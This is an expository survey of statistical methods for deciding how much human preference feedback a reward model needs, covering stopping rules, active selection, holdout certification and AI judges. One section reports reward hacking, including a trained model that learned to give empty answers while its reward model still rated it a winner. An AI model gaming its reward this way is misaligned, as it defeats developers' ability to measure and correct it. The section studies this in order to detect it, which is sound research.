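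Gupta and colleagues used a confidence region that was valid only if the sequence of queries did not depend on the votes. Their adaptive method therefore worked in batches. After each batch, it eliminated weak candidates, discarded the votes and started a new estimate. It still needed up to 12 times fewer samples than their non-adaptive method. The newer confidence regions let the analyst keep every vote.

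Zeng and colleagues use such a region to combine pairwise votes with direct ratings of single answers, and collect more of whichever kind gives more information for its cost. Their method needed fewer queries in simulations with 3 to 13 answers, but they have not tested it on real feedback. They also warn that combining the two kinds may invalidate the guarantee if people's ratings and votes reflect different preferences.

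### Accurate weights, the best answer or a good policy

The number of comparisons needed depends on whether the developer wants accurate weights, the best answer from a given list, or a language model that gives good answers after training. In the two-feature example, estimating both the sum and the difference of the weights with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,370 comparisons by the fixed-sample formula. About 950 of these are lopsided comparisons that measure only the sum. Deciding whether the accurate answer is better than the clear one takes about 280 comparisons and doesn't require knowing the sum.

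If the developer only wants an answer close to the best, even fewer votes may be enough. The analyst can stop when, for every θ in the region, the chosen answer scores at most ε below the best one. With ε = 0.5 and the same 60–40 split, the analyst can stop after about 50 votes using the mixture. The rejected answer might still be better, but raters would then prefer it at most 62% of the time. This rule also lets the analyst stop when two answers are exactly tied, whereas a search for the single best answer could continue forever.

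For a language model, the equivalent goal is a good policy, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues measure how far the final policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. Finding a good policy can take fewer comparisons than estimating the weights accurately, because errors about answers that the policy never gives do no harm. But the comparisons have to cover the relevant answers.

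Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example in which collecting more comparisons may not help identify the best of three answers. The best answer has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. An existing algorithm favours answers whose rewards are still uncertain, and compares pairs drawn from its current policy. If the first comparison leaves out the best answer, the algorithm may keep comparing the two worse ones, which gives no information about how either compares with the best.

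A large number of comparisons is not evidence that the policy is good. The policy has at least a 16% probability of staying well below the optimum for $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With $r_{\max}=1$ and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. With β = 0.02, which is close to values used in practice, it is more than $10^{21}$. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, which avoids this problem.

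### Why the guarantee does not extend to neural reward models

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its output layer with one that returns a score. They then train all the parameters together, so the features change as comparisons arrive, but the linear theory requires fixed features.

A developer who trained only the last layer, keeping the pretrained features fixed, would still have thousands of weights to fit. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a relatively small model. With a million comparisons and plausible limits on the sizes of the features and weights, Lee and colleagues' formula allows the log-probability to fall about 35,000 below its maximum, or 0.035 per comparison. If raters split 63 to 37 on every pair, a reward model that predicted those odds would also beat random guessing by about 0.035 per comparison. The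 region would therefore include reward models that miss preferences of that size altogether. Only 3 of the 35,000 comes from α, so accepting a higher error rate would hardly shrink the region.

The theory also assumes that some θ gives the correct probability for every vote. If none does, there are no true weights for the region to contain, but the region can still shrink around weights that depend on which pairs the developer chose to show. In the simulation with a gap of 0.0001, if a quality missing from the features added 0.001 to the runner-up's true score, the runner-up would be the best answer, and the method would probably have rejected it with high confidence. Gupta and colleagues tested their method with a different distribution of rater errors and it still identified the right answer, but the true scores in that test were also exactly linear.

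Disagreement among raters can make a Bradley–Terry model wrong even if it would describe each rater perfectly on their own. Suppose half the raters care only about accuracy and half only about clarity, each with a weight of 4. An answer with just one of these qualities then beats an answer with neither 74% of the time. Bradley–Terry weights fitted to these results predict that an answer with both qualities would beat one with neither 89% of the time, but it would actually win 98% of the time. More votes from the same raters would not remove this error. The developer also has to decide whose preferences the model should represent, because an average score may not match any rater's preferences.

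In their April 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues discuss these problems together with adaptive collection and uneven samples of prompts. They conclude that developing statistical inference that is valid under these conditions "remains largely open". The results for linear rewards are consistent with this, since they allow adaptive collection but need fixed features and a correct model. No known stopping rule has a comparable guarantee for the reward models that developers normally train.

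### What developers use instead

The most common substitute is a validation curve. The developer trains reward models on increasing amounts of data and plots how well each predicts comparisons left out of its training data. A flattening curve suggests that more of the same data will add little. However, the curve only measures average accuracy, and training the language model can lead it to produce unusual answers that the reward model misjudges.

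Developers can also train an ensemble of reward models and check where their scores disagree. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of errors that only one model makes. Developers can also subtract a penalty from an answer's score when the models disagree on it. But models that share training data and a pretrained starting point can all make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that a score is right.

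An approximate posterior gives a range of plausible scores from a single model, for instance by treating its last layer as a linear model with fixed features. This helps in choosing what to ask raters next. The probabilities may still be wrong, because the method leaves out uncertainty about the features and depends on the linear model's other assumptions. All of these methods can show where a reward model is still uncertain, but none of them controls the chance of stopping too soon.

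### How accuracy grows with more comparisons

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the number of comparisons used to train a reward model affects the quality of the answers it selects. In place of human raters, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models trained on these labels then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the large model scored the selected answers.

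The improvement over an unselected answer closely followed

$$a+b\sqrt{\ln M},$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on ln *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The choice between the two hardly affects planning. Increasing *M* from 300,000 to 3 million would add about 30% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 according to the first curve, and about 37% according to the second.

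Neither curve flattens. Meta's reward model for Llama 2 was also still improving after more than a million comparisons. A developer who waits for a plateau may never stop, so it makes more sense to ask whether doubling the number of comparisons again is worth the cost.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the improvement in a simplified model, where the true scores of answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

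$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2\rho M)\}}.$$

*K* measures how far training may move the language model from its starting point, and ρ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If the developer keeps the language model close to where it started, extra comparisons eventually stop raising the limit. With few comparisons, letting the model move further doesn't raise the limit either. The number of comparisons worth buying therefore depends on how strongly the developer plans to optimize against the reward model.

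The experiment does not show how many human votes a developer needs, because the large model's labels had none of the disagreement found among people, and even the noisy labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The researchers also increased *M* by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and part of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. The researchers leave adaptive collection to future work.

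Results are less regular with larger datasets from real people. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, using users' votes as preferences. The models steadily improved at detecting answers with deliberate flaws. On questions with a correct answer, mainly the larger models improved. On subjective preferences, models of every size showed no clear trend.

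A curve can flatten because the training data and the test reflect different preferences, even when the model has more to learn about people's tastes. This may explain the flat subjective results. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models became less influenced by style as they saw more data, while some of the tests rewarded longer or more elaborate answers. Extrapolating from a smooth curve is also risky because the curve can change without warning. The largest model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, although this was a single run.

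The source of the data mattered as well as the amount. When trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum, the same model scored 84% on a standard benchmark with StackExchange data, 77% with Reddit data and 69% with Quora data.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when they checked and filtered existing preference data. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their initial reward model. Accuracy kept rising with checked data, and about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

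They also tested what made the human checks useful. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. With extra guidance on what to look for in each case, annotators raised it by 1.1 points, and when they also followed a strict procedure and could use search engines and AI assistants, they raised it by 3.2 points. The gain of 0.4 could be chance, since the sets of pairs used in the three tests differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment began, but the gain of 3.2 is much harder to explain that way.

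A developer whose validation curve has flattened should try better instructions or a different source of data before concluding that the reward model has had enough comparisons. A small trial can compare the options at equal cost. For example, if 10,000 quick judgments cost as much as 2,000 careful ones, the developer can train a reward model on each set and compare the two.

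## Does choosing informative comparisons distort the reward model, and how can its accuracy be certified?

Once a reward model has some training, a developer can use active learning, which means sending raters only the pairs where the model's predictions are least certain instead of pairs drawn at random. This may give the same accuracy with fewer labels, but the labelled pairs no longer resemble the ones the reward model will have to score.

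### How uncertainty picks the next pair

Most methods start with several reward models that fit the existing labels about equally well, such as an ensemble. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe two common selection rules. The simpler one picks the pair on which the models disagree most about the winner. The other picks the pair with the highest information gain,

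$$H\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^M p_k\Bigr)-\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^M H(p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that model *k* gives to the first answer, and $H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures how unpredictable a vote is, in bits.

Suppose two pairs both have an average prediction of 50%. If every model predicts 50% on the first pair, the gain is zero, because neither vote would favour one model over another. If half the models predict 90% on the second pair and half predict 10%, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, because either vote would be strong evidence against half of the models.

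### When the Bradley–Terry model is right

Let $q_i$ be the probability, given all earlier pairs and labels, that the rule picks pair *i*. For a reward model with parameters θ, the probability of the whole record is

$$\prod_i q_i\,P_\theta(\text{label}_i\mid\text{pair}_i).$$

Like the stopping rule in a Bayesian analysis, $q_i$ depends only on the record, so it cannot affect which θ fits best.

If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the developer can fit the reward model in the usual way. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that, under that model, the best fit to unlimited data gives the correct preference probability for every pair the data cover, however often each pair appears.

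The usual margins of error are less reliable. They assume that estimates from repeated studies would follow a bell curve, which can fail if the results determine how much data the developer collects. Suppose raters are evenly divided between detailed and brief answers. The developer buys 100 labels, then 900 more only if detailed answers are ahead. Slightly more than half of such studies end after 100 labels, with the estimated preference for detailed answers at or below one half. The rest end after 1,000 labels, usually with an estimate very close to one half. The estimates form a lopsided curve with an average of 0.482 instead of 0.5.

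The confidence bound in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) holds only if the choice of pairs does not depend on the labels. After the main rounds, the algorithm therefore sends all the pairs from those rounds to raters again and fits the final reward model to the new labels alone. The anytime-valid regions for linear rewards don't need this second round of labeling.

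### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues also show what the fit recovers when no reward model matches the raters exactly. It minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} s\;D\bigl(p_{\text{true}}\,\|\,p_{\text{fitted}}\bigr),$$

where *s* is the pair's share of all comparisons and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the fitted probability describes votes that follow the true one. If some reward model makes every *D* zero, the shares don't matter. Otherwise, the fit accepts larger errors on rare pairs to reduce the errors on common ones. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly proves that the best Bradley–Terry reward model depends on how the developer samples the answers.

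For example, suppose a reward model has a single weight, for detail, and ignores the prompt. Raters prefer the more detailed answer 70% of the time on coding prompts, but 40% on casual questions. Coding prompts make up 20% of what users ask.

With randomly chosen prompts, the detailed answer wins 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46% of comparisons. The weight is then −0.16, so the reward model scores brief answers higher. If an active rule instead takes half of its labels from coding prompts, the detailed answer wins 55% of comparisons and the weight becomes +0.20. The reward model then scores detailed answers higher, even though they lose more often than they win among real users. Collecting more labels with the same mix would only make the developer more confident in the wrong sign.

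A reward model that could distinguish coding prompts from casual ones would be right with either mix. Neural reward models can do this, so this distortion should affect them less. But they may still average over differences that don't show in the prompt, such as differences between raters.

### What the 2026 experiments found

Three papers from 2026 compare active selection with random selection and reach different conclusions.

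*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Models with up to 7 billion parameters wrote several answers to each prompt during training. The active rule picked the prompts for which the model's output was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in the scores implied by the model. Reward models or versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels and measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model before DPO.

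Random selection gave a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 settings, including all six with GPT-5 labels. With the standard GPT-5, for example, it reached 54.7%, compared with 49.0%. Each average comes from only three runs, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may help by preventing a model's abilities from collapsing. In one setting, a 2-billion-parameter model lost an average of 12 points of benchmark accuracy with random selection and almost none with active selection. But in another, a 3-billion-parameter model lost 9 points with active selection and gained 1 with random selection. They also object that each active cycle took 181 seconds instead of 9. The delay matters when an AI supplies the labels, but three minutes of computing is minor compared with collecting a batch of human judgments.

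Zhao and Jun selected from a fixed pool of human comparisons that Anthropic had published. They trained only the last layer of the reward model and bought labels in batches of 50. Their practical rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{uncertainty about the lead}-|\text{estimated lead}|,$$

where the lead is the difference in score between the two answers. If the lead is very uncertain but clearly positive, the winner is already known and the pair needs no more labels.

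Over 50 random splits of the data, this rule predicted held-out human choices better than random selection and four other active rules. A rule that considered only uncertainty did well at first and then improved slowly, while a rule that picked the closest contests started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to choose the best of eight new answers, and scored the choices with two larger reward models. The new rule's choices scored higher on average than those of all five alternatives, although some confidence intervals included zero.

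In Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), *ActiveUltraFeedback*, 30 models of very different quality answered each prompt, and an AI judge supplied the labels. For DPO, picking the most uncertain pairs raised the average benchmark score by only 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Two new rules that pick pairs with a large expected gap in quality raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones.

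The advantage was smaller for reward models. The most uncertain pairs raised the score on a reward-model benchmark by 0.297 and random pairs raised it by 0.278, a difference within the study's margin for noise. The two large-gap rules raised it by 0.312 and 0.339. They also needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

One method included for comparison used no judgments and always treated the answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than the answer from a related model with 0.6 billion. It gave the largest average gain after DPO, 0.137, but produced a poor reward model, with a gain of only 0.100. A large gain after DPO is therefore not evidence that the reward model has learned people's preferences.

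| Study | Source of the pairs | Labels | Outcome measured | Active compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | The model in training | Reward models and GPT-5 | Win rate after DPO | Usually no better |
| Zhao and Jun | Fixed pool | People | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Better with the new rule |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 different models | AI judge | Benchmarks after DPO and for reward models | Better with large gaps, not with high uncertainty |

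The source of the pairs probably explains much of the disagreement. Two answers from the same model are often similar, so a selection rule has little to choose from, whereas 30 models provide many pairs with an obvious winner. It also matters whether the pairs are used for DPO or to train a reward model, because DPO seems to benefit from strong contrasts, while a reward model also has to judge close pairs.

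Zhao and Jun's experiment is the most relevant for a developer who buys human labels to train a reward model. Their test pairs came from a random split, so any distortion from the uneven training mix must have been smaller than the benefit. But they kept the features fixed, and the result may not hold when all the parameters change during training. It would be sensible to test an active rule against random selection on a small budget before relying on it.

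### Why accuracy on the chosen pairs misleads

Suppose a reward model agrees with a rater on 77% of ordinary pairs and 52% of hard ones, and 20% of the pairs it will score in use are hard. Its overall accuracy in use will be 0.8 × 77% + 0.2 × 52% = 72%. A developer who tests it only on pairs selected by an uncertainty rule may measure 52%, and one who tests it only on pairs with large gaps may measure 77% or more, so neither test gives its accuracy in use.

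The simplest solution is a holdout set. The developer draws pairs at random from the same population as the pairs in use, has raters label them, and keeps them out of training. The active rule can then choose training pairs in any way without affecting the check.

The other solution is to weight the actively chosen labels, as Chatbot Arena did for its votes. Each label's weight is the pair's probability under random sampling divided by its probability under the active rule. Suppose the rule takes a random pair 10% of the time and a hard pair otherwise. Hard pairs then make up 92% of the labels instead of 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.20/0.92, or about 0.22. Ordinary pairs make up 8% instead of 80%, so each gets a weight of 10. The weighted accuracy averages 72%, which matches the accuracy on randomly sampled pairs. Using these weights in training also restores the original mix, so in the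 example with the single weight for detail, the reward model would again score brief answers higher.

Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, make this weighting valid at any stopping time. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the reward model agrees with the rater on label *i* and 0 if not, and let $w_i$ be the weight. To test whether the accuracy is *m*, the analyst multiplies the gambler's capital after each label by

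$$1+\lambda_i(w_iX_i-m),$$

where the analyst sets $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1/*m* before seeing the label. If the accuracy really is *m*, then $w_iX_i$ averages *m* whatever happened before, so the bet is fair. Discarding the values of *m* for which the capital reaches 1/α gives a lower confidence limit. The same calculation with disagreements in place of agreements gives an upper limit, and the analyst divides α between the two.

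The selection probabilities can change after every label, but the developer must record them. As with Arena's votes, none can be zero, so a rule that picks the most uncertain pairs must also take some pairs at random.

Weighting can waste much of the data, though. With 1,000 labels, the approximate 95% margins of error for a single planned look in this example are:

| Labels used to estimate accuracy | Margin of error |
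|---|---|
| 1,000 random labels | ±0.03 |
| 1,000 active labels, weighted | ±0.15 |
| Only the 100 of these that the rule took at random | ±0.09 |
| 1,000 active labels, weighted and combined with good predictions | ±0.07 |

Weighting all 1,000 labels gives a less precise estimate than discarding 900 of them, because the few ordinary pairs have large weights. Waudby-Smith and colleagues reduce the noise by first predicting each outcome, here 77% or 52% agreement, and then weighting only the prediction errors. Poor predictions make the interval wider but don't invalidate it. Weighting is useful for labels the developer has already collected, but a random holdout is simpler and more precise for new ones.

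### Certifying 72% agreement

Suppose the developer finishes training a reward model, draws 1,000 new pairs at random and gets one rater's judgment on each. The reward model gives the higher score to the rater's choice on 720 of them.

If the developer fixed the sample at 1,000 pairs beforehand, the ordinary 95% interval for the agreement rate is about 0.69 to 0.75. If the developer was watching the results and could have stopped at any time, the confidence sequence from the uniform mixture gives a wider interval, about 0.67 to 0.77. A developer who requires at least 68% agreement could approve the reward model using the fixed-sample interval, but not yet using the confidence sequence. If agreement stayed at 72%, the confidence sequence would exclude 68% after about 1,760 labels.

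Both intervals work for a neural reward model of any size, even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. They don't need a theory of how the reward model learned, because they only estimate how often one finished model agrees with raters on new pairs.

### Why retraining spends the holdout

The guarantee holds only if the holdout labels did not influence the reward model. In the extreme case, where the developer trains on all 1,000 holdout pairs, a reward model that memorized them would agree with the raters on every pair, whatever its accuracy on others.

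The holdout score can overstate accuracy if the developer uses it to decide what to change, even if the holdout pairs are kept out of training. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 72%, and keeps the one that does best on the holdout. If their errors are independent, the winner's score will average almost 75%. Similar versions tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. A confidence sequence doesn't correct for this choice, just as it doesn't correct for choosing among private variants on a leaderboard.

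If all 20 versions exist before the developer looks at the holdout, a Bonferroni correction is enough. Each version gets an error level of 0.05/20, which widens the fixed-sample margin from about ±0.028 to ±0.043. If the developer looks at the results and then trains a new version, the safe choice is to buy a new random holdout. The old holdout can go into the training data.

Alternatively, the developer can test the current reward model on each new random pair before training on it, so the model is always tested on labels it has not seen. But this gives the average accuracy of all the successive versions, and the latest one could be better or worse. Waudby-Smith and colleagues construct confidence sequences for such averages of a quantity that changes over time.

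### Why an accurate reward model can still be exploited

The holdout contains answers from the language model before optimization. Optimization then makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly because the reward model is wrong about them, an effect researchers call reward hacking.

Liu and colleagues explain that developers usually limit it with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, full optimization multiplies the probability of each answer by

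$$e^{r/\beta},$$

where *r* is its score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the original model's answers has a flaw that the reward model wrongly rewards, scoring these answers 1 point higher than all the others. With β = 0.1, optimization makes each of them about 22,000 times as likely relative to the rest, so their share of all answers grows from 0.01% to 69%. With β = 0.2, their share would reach only about 1.5%.

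The holdout would probably not reveal the flaw, because a sample of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of containing no such answer. Even with an unlimited holdout, the flaw could change overall accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, since it would affect at most 2 pairs in 10,000. A certified accuracy of 72%, or even 99%, therefore does not rule out reward hacking.

In an extreme example, Oh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with labels from a reward model designed for safety. In samples of 16 answers, the average length fell from 206 characters to 97 after 100 training steps and 4 after 300. From step 500, all 16 answers were empty, yet the reward model gave the trained model a win rate above 70% against its starting point. A holdout of ordinary answers would contain few or no empty ones.

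### Fresh feedback on the new answers

The developer can respond by collecting new labels on the optimized model's current answers. If raters see empty answers, they will reject them, and the next reward model can learn from those rejections. Anthropic and Meta collected feedback in roughly weekly rounds for a similar reason.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested a much faster cycle at Google DeepMind. They updated the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter language model after every 64 labels, and used uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched ordinary training that used 200,000 labels on the original model's answers. They expect a million labels to match a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

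A larger reward model, trained on human feedback, supplied the labels and measured the final win rates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fresh labels can reduce the amount of data needed, but it could not detect answers that exploited a flaw in the larger model. Earlier methods of continuous updating performed well for a while and then deteriorated sharply, according to Asghari and colleagues, who prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal.

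The model that learned to give empty answers also got fresh labels on its own output throughout training, but they came from the reward model it was exploiting, so they repeated the mistake. Fresh feedback corrects a flaw only if the people or systems providing it can detect it.

After each round of optimization, the developer should have people judge a new random sample of answers. Checking how often the reward model agrees with raters on pairs of new answers is useful, but lower agreement could mean either that the reward model is flawed or that the new answers are closer in quality and harder to tell apart.

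Comparing the optimized model with its predecessor is more direct. If the reward model's scores keep rising while raters start to prefer the predecessor, the developer should stop optimizing and collect more feedback. This check is inexpensive because a few hundred judgments are enough to detect a clear preference for either model.

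## Can scores from AI judges let human labelling stop sooner?

Collecting new human judgments for each version of a model costs money. An AI judge, which is a language model used to rate answers, can score far more answers than people can for the same price. But its average score may be off by an unknown amount, and scoring more answers does not reduce that error. A developer can combine the two by using the judge to score every answer and having people label a random sample of them.

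### Correcting a biased judge

Suppose an AI judge compares models A and B on 10,000 prompts and prefers B on 60% of them. Human raters then judge a random 500 of the same prompts. On those 500, the AI judge prefers B 62% of the time and the raters prefer B 57% of the time. The AI judge overstates B's win rate by about 5 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 5 = 55%.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. The human ratings alone would have given a win rate of 57%. The judge's scores suggest that the 500 prompts happened to favour B by about 2 points more than the full 10,000 did, and the correction removes that difference.

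Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the rater prefers B on prompt *i* and 0 if not, let $f_i$ be the judge's score for the same prompt, and let $\bar f$ be the judge's average over all the prompts. With *n* human labels, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\bar f+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i-f_i).$$

The second term has the right average whatever mistakes the judge makes, because the labelled prompts are a random sample. A constant bias in the judge's scores doesn't affect the estimate, since the analyst subtracts it. The precision depends on how much $Y_i-f_i$ varies from one comparison to the next, and therefore on how well the judge predicts individual human labels.

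The table assumes that B's true win rate is 55% and that the judge picks B 60% of the time, so the judge's bias is 5 points in every row. It gives the number of human labels needed for an ordinary 95% interval of ±0.05 with a planned sample, when the judge has scored a very large number of prompts. Without the judge, the same interval would take 380 human labels.

| Judge agrees with the individual rater | Labels with the full correction | Labels with the best weight on the judge |
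|---|---|---|
| 90% | 150 | 137 |
| 80% | 303 | 246 |
| 70% | 457 | 323 |

With 70% agreement, the full correction needs more labels than using no judge. The method in the last column avoids this by multiplying the judge's scores, wherever they appear in the formula, by a weight chosen to minimize the variance. The fraction of labels saved is then ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the raters' choices, and a judge with no correlation gets a weight of zero.

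Preferences are hard to predict this well. *Trust or Escalate*, a study of when to rely on AI judges, found that GPT-4-turbo's plain verdicts matched the human choice on 72% of comparisons between chatbot answers and 76% of comparisons between summaries. Newer judges may do better, but disagreement among raters limits how much. In the earlier example, where raters prefer B 80% of the time on half the prompts and 30% on the rest, a perfect judge would predict both percentages exactly but not which rater will answer, so it would save only 25% of the labels.

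A pilot can give a rough estimate of how much human labelling the AI judge's scores will save. If 200 human labels show a correlation of 0.6 with the judge's scores, the estimated saving is 36%, with a plausible range of about 25% to 50%.

### How CELEUS labels a fixed pool

The intervals in the table hold only for a sample size chosen in advance. To stop at any time, the analyst can bet on the corrected values instead of the raw votes. *CELEUS* (June 2026) develops this idea for measuring one model's error rate, and also lets the analyst choose which items to label.

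The method starts with a fixed pool of *N* items drawn at random from the population of interest. Before any labelling, each item gets a surrogate score $s_j$, a guess at whether the model's answer is wrong. In the main experiments, this score was calculated from the evaluated model's own uncertainty. If the model gives one answer a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the score is $1-0.9^2-0.1^2=0.18$.

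A smaller model then helps decide which items to label. An item's priority is 0.18, the surrogate score itself, if the smaller model gives the same answer as the evaluated model, and 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 if it gives the other answer. Items with higher priority are more likely to be labelled next, but every remaining item keeps at least 40% of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, a minimum called the floor.

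When item *i* comes up, the analyst learns $y_i$, which is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and calculates

$$S=\frac1N\Bigl(\sum_{\text{already labelled}}y_j+\sum_{\text{not yet labelled}}s_j\Bigr)+\frac{y_i-s_i}{N\,q_i},$$

where $q_i$ was the item's chance of selection and item *i* still counts as not yet labelled. The first part fills the gaps in the human labels with surrogate scores. The second part corrects them. In a pool of 1,000 with a first part of 0.30, an item with a score of 0.18, a selection chance of 0.002 and a wrong answer gives $S=0.30+0.82/2=0.71$.

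Single values of *S* are erratic, but they are right on average. Dividing by $q_i$ cancels the uneven selection, as in Chatbot Arena's weighting of votes, so the expected correction is

$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{not yet labelled}}(y_j-s_j).$$

Adding this to the first part replaces every surrogate score with the true result, so the sum is exactly the pool's error rate. This holds whatever the earlier labels were, so a bet on *S* at the right odds is fair.

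CELEUS runs such a bet for each candidate error rate, with half the starting capital on the true rate being higher and half on it being lower. It discards the candidate when the total reaches 40. The threshold is 40 because this part of the method uses only half of the 5% error allowance, and the other half covers the step from the pool to the population. Labelling stops when the final interval is narrower than a chosen width (0.05 in the experiments) or when no items are left.

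### What the surrogate scores saved

In tests on three benchmarks, CELEUS reached this width with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than a standard betting method that sampled uniformly. The figures are medians over six pairs of models and 50 runs each:

| Benchmark | Items in the pool | Standard betting | CELEUS without surrogates | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
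| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

*CELEUS* reports that the surrogates give a further improvement of 10% to 23%. These figures match differences in percentage points of the standard method's total, such as 54 − 44 = 10 on SST-2. Compared with the version of CELEUS that samples uniformly and uses no surrogates, the reduction is 18% to 37%. This second range is a better measure of the combined contribution of AI scores and the choice of items they make possible.

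The version without surrogates accounted for most of the total saving, needing 37% to 46% fewer items than the standard method. Drawing items without replacement explains little of this, because the method examined only a few percent of each pool. The two methods' bets therefore probably differ in efficiency.

A sample with its size fixed in advance would have needed even fewer labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2,952 random labels guarantee an interval of ±0.025 whatever the true error rate, without any scores from AI judges. CELEUS makes more sense for a developer who wants to watch the interval and be able to stop at any width than for one who only needs a precision chosen in advance.

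These main experiments revealed the benchmarks' existing answers one at a time, as if a person had just supplied them, instead of collecting new human judgments. The savings could be smaller for preference votes, which are harder to predict than the correct topic of a news story.

*CELEUS* also tested Cer-Eval, a 2025 method that groups similar items to reduce the number of evaluations. Cer-Eval's guarantee covers groups fixed in advance, but its practical version keeps redrawing them based on the results so far. In a synthetic test with known true values, its nominal 95% interval missed the true value at the stopping point in 16.1% of runs, compared with 2.1% to 3.0% for the betting methods. Adaptive grouping could still give valid intervals, but the proof would have to account for the regrouping.

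Even so, Cer-Eval did not make up for the risk by needing fewer labels. On MMLU, CELEUS needed 16% to 37% fewer labels than Cer-Eval, averaged over three runs for each pair of models.

### Why a small pool limits the precision

Labelling every item in the pool would reveal the pool's error rate exactly, but the pool is itself a sample. CELEUS therefore widens its interval on each side by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha_2)}{2N}},$$

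where $\alpha_2$ is the error share reserved for this step. With 1,000 items and $\alpha_2=0.025$, this is ±0.047, however many of the items people label. The final interval can then never be narrower than 0.094. A target width of 0.05 needs a pool of more than 3,500 items before there is any room for uncertainty about the pool itself.

Part of this arises because the formula is conservative. The rest is real uncertainty that no judge can remove by scoring the same items again. Even with all 1,000 items labelled, the ordinary interval for the population would be about ±0.031 if the error rate were near one half.

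With 100,000 items, the extra margin falls to about ±0.005. Developers usually have plenty of prompts, so the main work in enlarging the pool is generating and scoring the answers. Someone who cares only about a fixed benchmark, and not about similar questions outside it, can leave out the correction.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, which avoids the separate step. Items arrive one by one from the population, as votes do on Arena. AI judges score each item on arrival, and the method sends it to a person with a probability that depends on how uncertain the human label seems. The resulting confidence sequence is for the population average itself.

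With three AI judges and recorded votes from Chatbot Arena, this method needed about 870 human labels on average for an interval 0.10 wide. The best competing method that used AI scores needed about 1,100, and the uniform mixture with human votes alone needs about 1,260 if the win rate is near one half. That suggests this method needs roughly 30% fewer human labels than the uniform mixture on real preferences, a reduction well below the headline figures for benchmarks.

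### Why items with confident predictions still need labels

Asking people less often about items the judge is almost certain of may save labels, but it means a large correction if such an item is selected and the judge is wrong. Every stake then has to be small enough that the worst possible correction would not use up the capital, even if that correction never happens.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) addresses this problem with predictions from a statistical model instead of an AI judge. The statistical model learns from earlier language models' results on the same questions, predicts which ones a new language model will get right, and updates its predictions after each answer. The method uses these predictions to help choose questions and calculate the bets. Their accuracy affects the width of the interval but not its validity.

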